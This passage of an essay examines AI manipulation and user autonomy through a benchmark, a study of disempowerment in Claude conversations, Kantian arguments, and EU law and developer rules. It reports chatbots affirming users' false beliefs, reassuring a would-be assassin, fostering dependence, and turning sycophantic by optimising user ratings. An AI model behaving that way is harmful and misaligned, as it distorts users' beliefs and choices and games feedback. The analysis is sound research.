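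The benchmark combines several accounts of autonomy. The palindrome messages take the user's values as given, as the endorsement account does. Correcting misinformation helps people respond to reasons, and leaving big decisions to users protects their authorship of their lives. These aims can conflict. Someone who had carefully decided to let a model choose for her could be autonomous on Frankfurt's account, but the model would lose points for doing so. An overall average therefore has no clear meaning, and Sturgeon and colleagues advise against using the scores as a leaderboard.

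People also disagree about which replies support agency. When 468 people rated 900 of the replies, the agreement between one person and the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect. The agreement between o3 and the human average was 0.58. Even a perfect judge would measure only what the models write, not whether users gain more control over their lives. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a newer test, also found relatively low scores for user agency, though it did not cover the learning modes some products offer.

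### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, examined what happens in actual use. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, of which they distinguished three kinds:

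- Reality distortion potential, as when a chatbot confirms a user's belief that intelligence agencies are stalking her.
- Value judgment distortion potential, as when a user lets the chatbot decide whether his partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential, as when a user has the chatbot write every message to someone she is dating.

The data were 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a scale from none to severe.

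The most common severe kind was reality distortion potential, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 such cases. The researchers found moderate or severe cases of any kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software development.

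One study of conversations with Claude found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs (0.048% of conversations) or taken actions that didn't fit their values (0.018%). Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

The severity ratings are rough. Over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

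These figures are not rates of manipulation, because users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts themselves, and reality distortion most often meant that the AI emphatically agreed with what they already believed. All of this can happen without anyone choosing an outcome in advance.

The study's definition is closest to the endorsement account, because it treats values as something each person must discover. It also requires accurate beliefs, which is more like responsiveness to reasons. The definition leaves out options and social position, since Sharma and colleagues hold that people can be empowered within any situation, even in prison. Raz's man in the pit could therefore count as fully empowered even though he has almost no autonomy in Raz's sense.

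### When users like the exchanges

Sharma and colleagues also analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

*Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) suggests that relying on AI can preserve autonomy when users freely ask for or endorse the guidance, direct it by their own goals, and evaluate it before adopting it. Users who asked Claude to script one message after another met the first condition. They may have chosen to defer to Claude as patients defer to doctors, and someone who struggles to write condolence letters has a good reason to ask for one. But many replied "perfect" and came back for the next message, seemingly without evaluating the script.

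Users may also approve of an AI system because they have come to rely on it. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) points out that a user who has gradually outsourced her judgment may be entirely satisfied, so her consent isn't evidence of autonomy. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) distinguishes having real authority over decisions from merely feeling free, and a user's approval could reflect only the feeling. But satisfaction isn't evidence against autonomy either. Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, examines the common charge that demanding theories of autonomy disrespect oppressed people by saying they lack it. A developer who treated every satisfied user as a victim would be open to the same charge.

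Conversations in which users had acted against their values got far fewer thumbs-up than average, partly because the researchers often identified such actions by the user's expressions of regret. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs got more thumbs-up than average. This second result is more worrying, because people who have come to believe something false don't know that anything has gone wrong, so their approval is little evidence of whether they are still governing themselves.

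People can be pleased with a result and still object to how it came about. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students generally rated an AI agent's work as successful but regretted that it had acted without their authorisation, especially when it handled email.

A developer that trained a model on thumbs-up ratings alone would probably reward the exchanges that Sharma and colleagues flagged, and standard training may not correct this. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then used a preference model, which scores replies during training, to pick the best ones. Its developers had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but choosing by its scores did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

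Developers could instead ask users a week later whether they had considered alternatives and would make the same decision again. This would catch some regret that a rating misses, but not false beliefs that the user still holds. Before drafting a user's tenth message to an ex, a chatbot could also ask whether the user wants it to write the message or help them work out what to say.

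## Respect and being treated as an object

Suppose the woman with the savings assistant has already decided to replace her overdraft with a particular cheaper loan. The operator doesn't know this, but shows her that loan at one in the morning because worried customers are more likely to accept, and she signs up a day earlier than she had planned. The loan helps her and fits her plans, so it is hard to say she has lost money or autonomy. Some philosophers would still say the operator wronged her by handling her instead of asking her.

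A colleague of the philosophers Fleur Jongepier and Jan Willem Wieland had a similar complaint about personalised adverts. The colleague said of the advertisers that "it's their indifferent attitude towards me that bothers me", and wasn't worried about buying the wrong shoes. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Jongepier and Wieland try to work out what could justify this complaint.

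### Kant, Strawson and Darwall

In the best-known rule on the subject, Immanuel Kant held that we must use the humanity in any person "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Kleingeld (2020) explains in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* that by "humanity" Kant meant the capacity to act on rational principles and set one's own ends. The rule allows people to use each other. In one of Kant's examples, a client uses a mason to build a house while the mason uses the client to earn money, and neither wrongs the other. It is difficult to say what the word "merely" adds to the rule.

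Strawson distinguishes ordinary involvement with people from the "objective attitude", in which we see a person as someone "to be managed or handled" (quoted in Bagnoli, 2021, *The objective stance and the boundary problem*). He was writing about free will, not manipulation, and he thought this attitude was sometimes appropriate. The Open University gives a child and an addict as examples of people towards whom he thought so. An operator that takes this attitude to all its customers treats competent adults as if nobody could reason with them.

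Stephen Darwall argues in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) that respect depends on how people address each other. Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You could try to make them feel sorry for you, so that they want your pain to stop. Or you could tell them to get off, which assumes that you have the authority to demand this and that they are answerable to you. Respecting people means recognising that they have this authority too.

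In variant B, the operator never tells the woman its reason for the timing. It could hardly offer that reason as an argument, because her being worried is not a reason to borrow. The notice in variant C at least gives her something to object to.

### An argument about political microtargeting

Jongepier and Wieland apply Kant's rule to political microtargeting, the use of personal data to send individual voters tailored messages. They discuss a Dutch study by Zarouali and colleagues (2020) in which software inferred from people's writing whether they were introverts or extraverts. Introverts responded more strongly to an advert that said the country's safety was at stake, and extraverts to one that said the country was safer than ever.

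Nobody knows whether such techniques affected the Brexit referendum or the American election of 2016. Jongepier and Wieland don't want the moral case to depend on this, and the small effects that researchers have found for political tailoring make their caution look sensible. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. It is wrong to use people merely as a means.
2. Someone who uses people without adequately caring whether they genuinely consent is using them merely as a means.
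3. A party that microtargets voters uses them to gain power.
4. Tricking voters is incompatible with adequately caring about their consent.
5. Microtargeting typically tricks voters.
6. So microtargeting typically wrongs voters, even if it changes no votes.

Step 2 requires an account of adequate care. Jongepier and Wieland list eleven ways to fall short of it, including keeping people uninformed, not checking that they have understood, making it harder to protest, and tricking them. Voters must consent to giving the party their vote. The party can't sensibly ask them to consent to manipulation, because few would agree and the warning would make the manipulation fail.

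Step 5 uses a borrowed example in which a politician tells a voter who dislikes immigrants about plans to curtail immigration, and tells a progressive voter about plans to fight discrimination against immigrants at work. The politician also promises the unemployed higher benefits, and promises people who worry about tax that benefits will be limited to one year. Each message might be true, but a voter who sees only one can't tell what the politician would put first.

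Every political party cares about consent in the sense that it wants votes. Jongepier and Wieland distinguish this from wanting people to make their own political choice. A party that wanted people to choose for themselves would tell everyone its real priorities.

Step 5 is the weakest, because a party that tells farmers about its farm policy and commuters about its train policy needn't mislead anyone. Jongepier and Wieland accept that microtargeting could respect voters in principle, but they think this is so unlikely in practice that a ban would not be an exaggerated response. A critic could also say that misleading voters is simply wrong, and that bringing in consent is a roundabout way to explain why. Jongepier and Wieland discuss this objection and say they disagree with each other about how to answer it.

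### What "merely as a means" could mean

Most readings of Kant's phrase start from his example of a man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it. Kant says the lender can't consent to this, and so doesn't share the borrower's end. Kleingeld and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* test several ways of turning this remark into a rule.

| Reading | A uses B merely as a means if | A difficult case |
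|---|---|---|
| Possible consent | B has no chance to refuse, for example because A is lying | A passer-by resuscitates an unconscious jogger |
| Sharing the end | B couldn't rationally pursue A's end along with B's own | Two players both want to be the champion |
| Actual consent | B hasn't genuinely agreed to the use | A stands where B will keep the sun out of A's eyes |
| Consent as the user's condition (Kleingeld) | A would use B whether or not B genuinely agreed | A doctor tries an experimental treatment on an unconscious patient |

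On the possible-consent reading, much depends on what the woman in variant B would be refusing. She can refuse the loan, but she can't refuse to have her worry used against her, because she doesn't know this is happening.

On the end-sharing reading, whether the operator wrongs her depends on her other plans. The operator's immediate end is that she takes the loan. If she has resolved to take on no new debt, she can't adopt that end without giving up her own. But if she already wanted the loan, she and the operator share the end. So nothing is wrong in the overdraft case on this reading, although it does explain why some deceptions seem harmless. Someone who lies to their sister-in-law to keep a surprise party secret has an end that the sister-in-law would happily share.

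Kleingeld objects to the actual-consent reading with the case of a dictator who forces members of a persecuted group into dangerous medical experiments. One victim happens to consent because he believes the results will benefit humanity. The dictator never cared whether anyone agreed, so it would be odd to say that she uses every victim except him merely as a means. Kleingeld concludes that consent isn't enough. Someone who uses another person must also have made that use depend on the person's consent, as a matter of moral principle.

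Jongepier and Wieland build on this view but relax it slightly. They allow people to care about consent partly to protect their own reputation, as long as they also care for moral reasons. They also require action, because a company that resolves to respect people's answers but then forgets to ask has shown little concern for their consent.

The jogger is no problem for Kleingeld, because a passer-by who is only trying to save her isn't using her. The person who wants shade is a harder case, but Jongepier and Wieland would presumably say that nobody needs to ask when the other person would obviously agree. In their example, lost hikers can normally follow a stranger down a mountain without asking, but two men following a woman should ask. This exception doesn't help an operator, which can't assume that its customers would agree to loan offers timed to their worries.

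Fahmy, in *Never Merely as a Means* (2023), questions whether consent is the right starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she holds that people use someone merely as a means when the use violates a duty they owe that person. This avoids the odd cases. But we would then need to know what the operator owes the woman before we could say that it used her merely as a means, so the phrase could no longer help us find out what it owes her.

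### Predicting people in order to help them

Predicting how someone will react and adapting to it is not disrespectful in itself. A good teacher predicts which exercise will confuse a pupil, and a good doctor may choose her words carefully for a patient who panics easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation warns of a related problem with relying too closely on Kant, whose idea of a rational agent seems so intellectual that any appeal to emotion might count as disrespect.

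The best reply is that the teacher's prediction helps her pupil understand, and the pupil can still ask questions or disagree. The doctor adjusts her tone but still asks whether the patient wants the operation. Jongepier and Wieland add that doctors usually have reasons of their own, such as job satisfaction, and so use their patients to some extent, though not merely as means. According to *On using people merely as a means in clinical research* (2010), even medical research that mainly benefits future patients can satisfy Kant's rule if the participants could consent to it and share its end.

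This answers the objection but narrows the claim. The respect view gives no reason to object to the savings assistant predicting that the woman will be worried, or adapting to her worry, unless the operator uses the prediction to get the answer it wants from her.

Operators may also steer users for the users' own good. For example, a charity's app might suggest moving money into savings on the evening after payday because customers feel optimistic then, and most might later be glad they agreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator who helps someone reach her own goal still imposes an end on her. That end is that she reaches the goal, and she isn't free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Kleingeld similarly says that Kant's rule forbids tricking an egoist into supporting a good cause.

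These replies show that people can have grounds for complaint even when the result is good, but not that such steering is always wrong overall. Kant thought that his rule had no exceptions, but many people would use one person without consent to save a million from a nuclear explosion. A weaker version is more plausible: using someone merely as a means always counts against an action, but other considerations can outweigh it. On this version, the charity's timing is at most a small wrong, which the charity could avoid by asking new customers whether they want suggestions timed this way.

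### Users who accept personalisation

In many cases, users' agreement to personalisation means very little, although operators often point to it. Jongepier and Wieland cite research that found people often don't read what companies disclose, don't understand it when they do, and don't use it even if they understand it. They also describe a website that put the option to accept its terms above a long passage of small text and hid a checkbox in that text. Users who missed the checkbox had allowed a bank to sell their information.

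Some users sincerely agree to being profiled, and many people like getting recipes that suit them. But someone who agrees to let an assistant remember her nut allergy hasn't agreed to let it offer her loans when she is anxious. Kleingeld's example of the dictator also shows why sincere agreement may not be enough, since the operator must be willing to stop if the user says no.

If an operator plainly asked, "May we show you loan offers when you seem worried about money?", and respected the answer, most of the mere-means argument against showing those offers would no longer apply. The request itself might still be wrong. Jongepier and Wieland give the example of asking the first woman who arrives at a meeting to make the coffee, which can insult her however polite the request is. Kleingeld agrees that people must not ask others to consent to degrading treatment. Asking to profit from someone's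 anxiety, at least late at night, may be a request of this kind.

### Disrespect without an attitude

An optimiser that shifts loan offers to the night has no attitude to anyone, so it can't hold the objective attitude. Any disrespect in variant D must come from the people who built or run the system, or from the purpose of the design.

For Kleingeld, whether someone is using another person depends on the first person's own reasoning. She imagines a woman at a music festival who, in the dark, sits on an unconscious man, thinking he is a large bag. The woman isn't using him as a means in Kant's sense, because she doesn't know that he is there. By the same reasoning, the operator in D isn't using the customers' anxiety, because it doesn't know about it. But it does know that it is using customers to earn commissions.

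Jongepier and Wieland go further and argue that ignorance is no excuse when someone should have known. In their example, a political party offers an advertiser a bonus for every extra voter and doesn't ask how the advertiser will find them. If the party doesn't care how, it may be using voters merely as means, even if it doesn't know that anyone targeted them. They speak of a "mindset" instead of a mental state so the idea can apply to parties and companies. They also warn against looking only for malice, since careless design can show a lack of concern too.

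This reply seems right, but it changes the complaint. The woman can say that the operator in D set up a process to get as many sign-ups as possible and never checked how the process got them, but she can't say that the operator considered her and saw only an object to be steered. Failing to check is negligence, and how serious it is depends on how easily the operator could have foreseen the result. One could instead locate the disrespect in the function of the timing, much as the indifference account does for manipulation. Then nobody needs to have been careless, but "disrespect" loses its usual connection with how one person regards another.

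### Whether a prediction can wrong someone

The mere-means argument doesn't apply to profiling that nobody acts on. Kleingeld distinguishes using people from merely regarding them as potentially useful, and Kant's rule covers only using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether using information about people's social media activity counts as using the people themselves. Jongepier and Wieland suggest that inferring people's personalities from their digital traces and then trying to steer them is wrong even if the attempt fails, but this is also a claim about use.

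Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone by itself. She draws on Strawson's point that people care a great deal about others' attitudes towards them, which she thinks include beliefs. In an example from Basu and Mark Schroeder (2019), a person with a history of alcoholism has been sober for eight months and manages not to drink at a reception, where a guest spills wine on their sleeve. At home, their spouse smells the wine and concludes that they have started drinking again. The evidence supports this conclusion, yet the spouse seems to owe an apology.

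Critics such as David Enoch and Levi Spectre deny that beliefs can wrong people. They can explain the apology differently, for example by saying the spouse should have asked before drawing a conclusion. A moral duty not to believe what the evidence supports also seems strange. Defenders can answer that we need more evidence to be entitled to a belief when being mistaken would hurt someone.

Even if Basu is right, her view probably does not apply to the savings assistant. The spouse owes the person some trust because of their relationship, and holds a belief that the person can resent. A note in the system's memory that the woman worries about money at night may not be anyone's belief, and if no employee reads it, nobody has an opinion of her that could hurt her.

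The operator did decide to build a system that draws such conclusions about every customer, and it may have wronged them by taking information out of the context in which they shared it or by preparing to exploit it. Those complaints concern the operator's actions, so profiling alone probably wrongs people much less often than the steering it makes possible. An exception might be an inference that someone has deliberately tried to prevent, such as one about the sexual orientation of a person who has kept it private.

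### Harm as the only thing that matters

A simpler view is that steering is wrong only when it has bad consequences. This explains why steering someone into an expensive loan is worse than steering them into buying a pointless e-book, without requiring anyone to identify the company's attitude. It also fits a case from Derek Parfit, in which a gangster regards the woman who sells him coffee as a mere tool and would treat her in whatever way suited him, but pays for his coffee and leaves because that is what suits him today. His attitude is appalling, but he doesn't seem to have done anything wrong in buying the coffee.

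The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a case that supports the opposite view. A salesman threatens his manager that unless she gives him the latest sales leads, he will tell the office she is a lesbian. Almost everyone there already knows, she takes the threat for a bad joke, and she gives him the leads because company policy entitles him to them. He hasn't harmed her, but many people would say he has wronged her. Others would say he has only revealed a bad attitude, as the gangster does. The salesman's case seems different because he acted on his attitude by threatening her.

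The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, a view that would leave no objection to manipulation that benefits people. A defender of this view could broaden it to count wider effects, such as the loss of trust if every assistant timed its suggestions to its users' moods. On the broader view, companies should respect customers because doing so has better results.

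Darwall thinks this gets the explanation wrong. Miller explains in *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism* that, for Darwall, people can have good reason to want the standing to demand something without having any reason to think they have it. It might be useful if everybody treated the woman as entitled to an honest approach, but that wouldn't show that she is. A consequentialist can reply that such entitlements consist of useful practices. Strawson may even side with the consequentialist, since McGeer (2014) reads his defence of holding people responsible as "avowedly consequentialist".

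### Manipulation as injustice

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, focuses on the person being manipulated rather than the manipulator. On this account, behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. The account therefore doesn't require the system to have intentions, or anyone to have a particular attitude. For example, if Iago had been an android, Othello would have had the same complaint about how he came to distrust Desdemona.

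The phrase "in the right way" excludes some cases. Suppose a kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar that contains only a piano, and she comes to love playing it. Her love resulted from an injustice, but it isn't manipulated, because she might have developed it anywhere she had a piano and free time. By the same test, the customer who signed a day early wasn't manipulated into wanting the loan, because she would have wanted it anyway.

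The account seems too broad in other cases. Klenk applies it to low bridges that keep some people from reaching a public beach, and concludes that the city's architecture manipulates them. It is more natural to say that the bridges exclude them. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint also acts because of an injustice, but this is coercion rather than manipulation.

We also need to know which rights people have before we can apply the account. Klenk says that the violated right may be a right to respect. If so, the account relies on the respect view and can't replace it. Sophie Gibert faces the same difficulty because she argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, so she needs to find such a right in every case of wrongful manipulation.

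### Variants B and D

The respect view has a strong case in variant B. The operator asks the woman to accept the loan at an hour it chose because she would be less likely to say no, and it hides that reason from her. If it would ignore a request to stop contacting her at night, it is using her merely as a means on Kleingeld's account, even if the loan saves her money. Someone who cares only about consequences would need to know how the loan worked out and what happens to trust in such assistants.

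The views divide differently on variant D. If consequences are all that matter, D is as bad as B whenever it leads to the same loans. Klenk's account could also treat them alike. Klenk accepts that in cases like D there may be nobody to blame for what has already happened, but says people still have a responsibility to prevent such cases. If the woman has a right not to have her anxiety exploited for profit, she can complain in both cases. On the respect view, D is usually less serious than B, because failing to find out about her anxiety is not as bad as deliberately using it.

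The views also lead to different remedies. An operator concerned only with consequences could keep showing the loan offers at one in the morning as long as it checked that borrowers ended up better off. One concerned with respect would ask the woman during the day whether she wants loan offers at night, and stop showing them if she said no.

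## Definitions in law and in developers' rules

Article 5(1)(a) and (b) of the European Union's AI Act ban some manipulation by AI systems and have applied since February 2025, but the Act doesn't define "manipulative". The most detailed guide to the bans is the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which explains each condition with examples.

The Commission justifies the bans in Kantian terms, saying that they protect autonomy and aim to stop AI systems that "reduce individuals to mere tools for achieving certain ends". The conditions for breaking the law are much narrower than this justification suggests.

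### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) applies only when four conditions hold together:

- Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
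- The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The original proposal for the EU AI Act covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, manipulative and deceptive techniques were added after amendments by the European Parliament.

The European Commission's definition of "subliminal" covers images that flash by too quickly to see. It also covers influence when people are unaware of how it works or how it affects their decisions or values. Franklin and colleagues had recommended almost the same wording in 2023. Klenk complained that definitions based on covertness don't specify what has to be hidden, and under the Commission's definition, it can be any of several things. On its own, this definition would cover even the estate agent's cookies, so the other conditions have to exclude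 such cases.

The European Commission interprets "purposefully manipulative" to include systems that learned manipulation from their training data or by gaming human feedback, whatever their developers intended. The ban also covers attempts at influence that people notice but can't resist, so a guilt trip could count.

Behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The line between learned and incidental manipulation is not obvious. Franklin and colleagues sensibly separate chance behaviour from a systematic pattern that serves an outcome.

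Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A chatbot that occasionally generates false information will usually fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health.

### Impaired decisions and significant harm

The European Commission draws on consumer law to decide whether a technique distorts behaviour. An authority doesn't have to prove that a particular customer changed her mind, only that the practice was likely to change the decision of an average person in the targeted group. Accurate information can also mislead if its presentation distorts the decision, so variant B can't be defended just by showing that its information is accurate.

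The average person is a poor standard for judging personalised systems. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot, for example, gave harmful advice mainly to a few vulnerable users, so an average user would have had no reason to complain. The Commission therefore allows authorities to consider specific individuals when the manipulation is closely tailored.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small harms add up. There is no fixed sum above which a financial loss becomes significant.

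This condition excludes a lot of manipulation. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Act allows this because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. So the Act requires outcome harm, or a good chance of it, and process harm alone is not enough. Anyone who agrees with Renzo that manipulators wrong people even when helping them will think the Act permits some wrongful manipulation. But the maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A fine that large would be hard to justify for every flattering sales pitch, and the Commission argues for a narrow reading because the fines are so high.

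### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) applies to systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It doesn't require a manipulative technique or an impaired ability to decide, but it still requires material distortion and significant harm.

The European Commission gives the example of an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are desperate for money. Being over-indebted or temporarily unemployed may also count as a specific situation. Loneliness doesn't count because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a).

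The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act included "known or predicted personality traits" in its list of vulnerabilities. Franklin and colleagues, who quote the draft, wanted to go further and protect a person's whole psychological profile, including how suggestible someone is. The final text leaves out personality, so a system that infers that a comfortably-off customer is anxious, and uses this to sell to her, isn't exploiting a vulnerability in the sense of Article 5(1)(b).

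### The savings assistant under the AI Act

The guidelines describe a case very close to variant B, in which a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are more likely to buy. The European Commission calls this manipulation, but that establishes only one of the four conditions.

On the figures used earlier, two thirds of the night-time loans depended on the timing, which is decent evidence of material distortion. The harm depends on the loan. If the loan replaces more expensive card debt, the operator has probably not broken the Act, however it chose the hour. If many borrowers predictably fall into arrears, the operator may well have broken it. If the woman is already over-indebted, Article 5(1)(b) may apply, and then the authority needn't show that the timing impaired her ability to make an informed decision.

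The notice in variant C would help the operator, because the Commission recommends transparency as one precaution and treats it as central to lawful persuasion. But a notice isn't a complete defence, because the ban also covers influences that people are aware of and can't resist. An authority would want to know whether customers who see the notice make better decisions, and the evidence on disclosure is mixed.

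The Act applies to variant D much as it does to B, because the effect is enough even though nobody intended the timing. The operator could argue that the timing was incidental, but this seems weak, since the optimiser systematically moved the offers to the night because this increased sign-ups. The operator would also have to explain why it rewarded sign-ups without checking what produced them. The Act is closer here to Klenk's indifference account than to Noggle's trickery account, on which D isn't manipulation.

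Variant D would be difficult to detect. National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and they can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone. But a customer in variant D sees an ordinary loan offer and has no reason to complain, and the evidence is in the operator's logs.

### Behaviour and preferences

Franklin and colleagues objected that the draft protected people's behaviour but not their preferences. A system could change what someone wants now but affect what they do only much later, when nobody would connect the two. The final text still refers to behaviour.

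The objection is now somewhat weaker. The European Commission counts interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as a way of impairing their decisions, and says the timing of the harm doesn't matter as long as the harm is reasonably likely. So the betting app that turned a man into a nightly gambler over a year could break the Act, even though he now bets because he wants to.

The ban does not cover systems that change what people want without leading them to a harmful decision, which would leave out the small shifts in political attitudes that researchers have produced by rearranging social media feeds. Slow changes are also hard to prove, because an authority can't observe how the gambler's tastes would have developed without the app.

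Franklin and colleagues proposed banning AI systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences. Their definition of a preference covers any mental process that produces a liking or disliking, so a music service that taught its users to like jazz might be banned. That would depend on what "distort" means, and defining it would require a theory of legitimate preference change that philosophers haven't supplied. A rule that requires a harmful decision is cruder, but an authority can apply it.

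### Chatbots that mirror their users

In the 1960s, a program called Eliza played a doctor by repeating part of the user's question in its answer, and its creator was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. Krook argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) that modern chatbots are far better at getting people emotionally involved because they can recognise a user's mood and reflect it back. Krook describes a British case in which a man planning to kill the Queen told a chatbot that he was an assassin, and it reassured him that he wasn't mad and would succeed.

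Krook worries most that a chatbot could deepen someone's despair over months, through thousands of exchanges that each look insignificant. Krook accepts that the Act covers harms that build up over time, but doubts that it will prevent this one. It is hard to identify a technique when the chatbot mostly agrees with the user, and nobody chose the outcome in advance. The causes are also hard to separate, because a person who becomes depressed while using a chatbot may have lost a job in the same month. Under the guidelines, a provider isn't responsible for outside factors that it couldn't reasonably foresee.

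Telling users they are talking to an AI doesn't solve this either. They can still become attached, and Krook cites evidence that such labels can even deepen their trust.

The Act does seem to cover the worst cases. One of the European Commission's examples of psychological harm is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and contributes to suicidal behaviour. Providers will also find it increasingly difficult to call mirroring unforeseeable, because OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update showed developers that training on users' ratings can produce it.

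### Laws with other thresholds

Consumer law may be a better route for someone in the woman's position. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that could change a consumer's decision to buy something, even if they don't cause significant harm. It applies only to dealings between businesses and consumers, whereas the AI Act also covers politics and private life.

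Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which also has no such threshold, bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. An example would be a marketplace that hid its cancel button behind five screens. However, the article does not apply where consumer or data protection law already covers the practice, and a savings chatbot that only talks to its own customers is probably not an online platform. In 2025 the Commission consulted the public on a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, to deal with addictive design and unfair personalisation.

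According to the European Commission, a separate EU regulation on political advertising allows advertisers to target people online using personal data only if they collected the data from those people and have their explicit consent. It also bans profiling based on special categories of data, such as religion or health. These rules do not depend on whether a message is manipulative. They would also allow a campaign to send contradictory messages to voters who had agreed to targeting, which was Jongepier and Wieland's main complaint.

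The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code from 2025, treats harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. It covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among powerful decision-makers. This is broader than Article 5 because it includes beliefs, but the emphasis on scale leaves out the manipulation of one ordinary person, for example over a loan.

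Texas took a much narrower approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025. The act's section on manipulation forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intention of inciting someone to harm themselves, harm others or commit a crime. Because the ban depends on the developer's or deployer's intent, it would not cover a chatbot that learned to encourage self-harm because users rated such responses highly.

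### Rules that developers set for their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, one of which is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". This describes a result for models to achieve, while earlier wording focused more on aims to avoid. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* referred to "avoiding steering users with an agenda", and an earlier list of OpenAI's principles ruled out using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation and for "undermining human autonomy". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the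 new version with the old one and found these prohibitions unchanged.

The new version also covers users who might later regret a decision, such as sending an angry email. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model may raise considerations that help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". This rule addresses the case of Alice well, where the assistant soothed her out of her wish to eat healthily because it expected her to be glad afterwards. It addresses gradual influence less well, because there the user makes each decision themselves.

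By Mowshowitz's account, however, another part of the update calls for the model to use what it remembers about a user where relevant, without overgeneralising, and to work the information in silently or naturally when possible. This makes conversations less awkward, but it also makes it harder for users to notice when a profile has shaped an answer, which is one concern of people who define manipulation by covertness.

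Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which the company uses in training its models, sets out the values and behaviour it wants from them. The January 2026 version mainly restricts methods. Claude shouldn't influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. This makes covertness a warning sign rather than part of the definition, which fits the cases of open manipulation better than Susser and colleagues' view does. But Claude itself has to judge which emotional appeals are relevant in a conversation. Noggle's account has a similar weakness with influencers who are sincere but mistaken.

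The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead sets a threshold for a model's capabilities. A model reaches the threshold if it could be used to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm on a large scale. Reaching the threshold calls for stronger safeguards. The threshold doesn't forbid particular replies, so a model could try to guilt-trip every user and remain below it if the attempts had little effect.

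| Rule | What it targets | What it can miss | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A method that impairs decisions, with a harmful result | Manipulation that does little damage or some good | National authorities |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting certain groups, with a harmful result | Weaknesses of personality or mood | National authorities |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | A method, namely interface design | Services that aren't platforms | National regulators and the Commission |
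| OpenAI's Model Spec | Steering as an aim, and loss of agency as a result | Steering by software around the model | Mostly OpenAI |
| Claude's constitution | A method | Appeals that Claude wrongly considers fitting | Mostly Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | The ability to cause a severe result | Small or ineffective manipulation | Mostly Google DeepMind |

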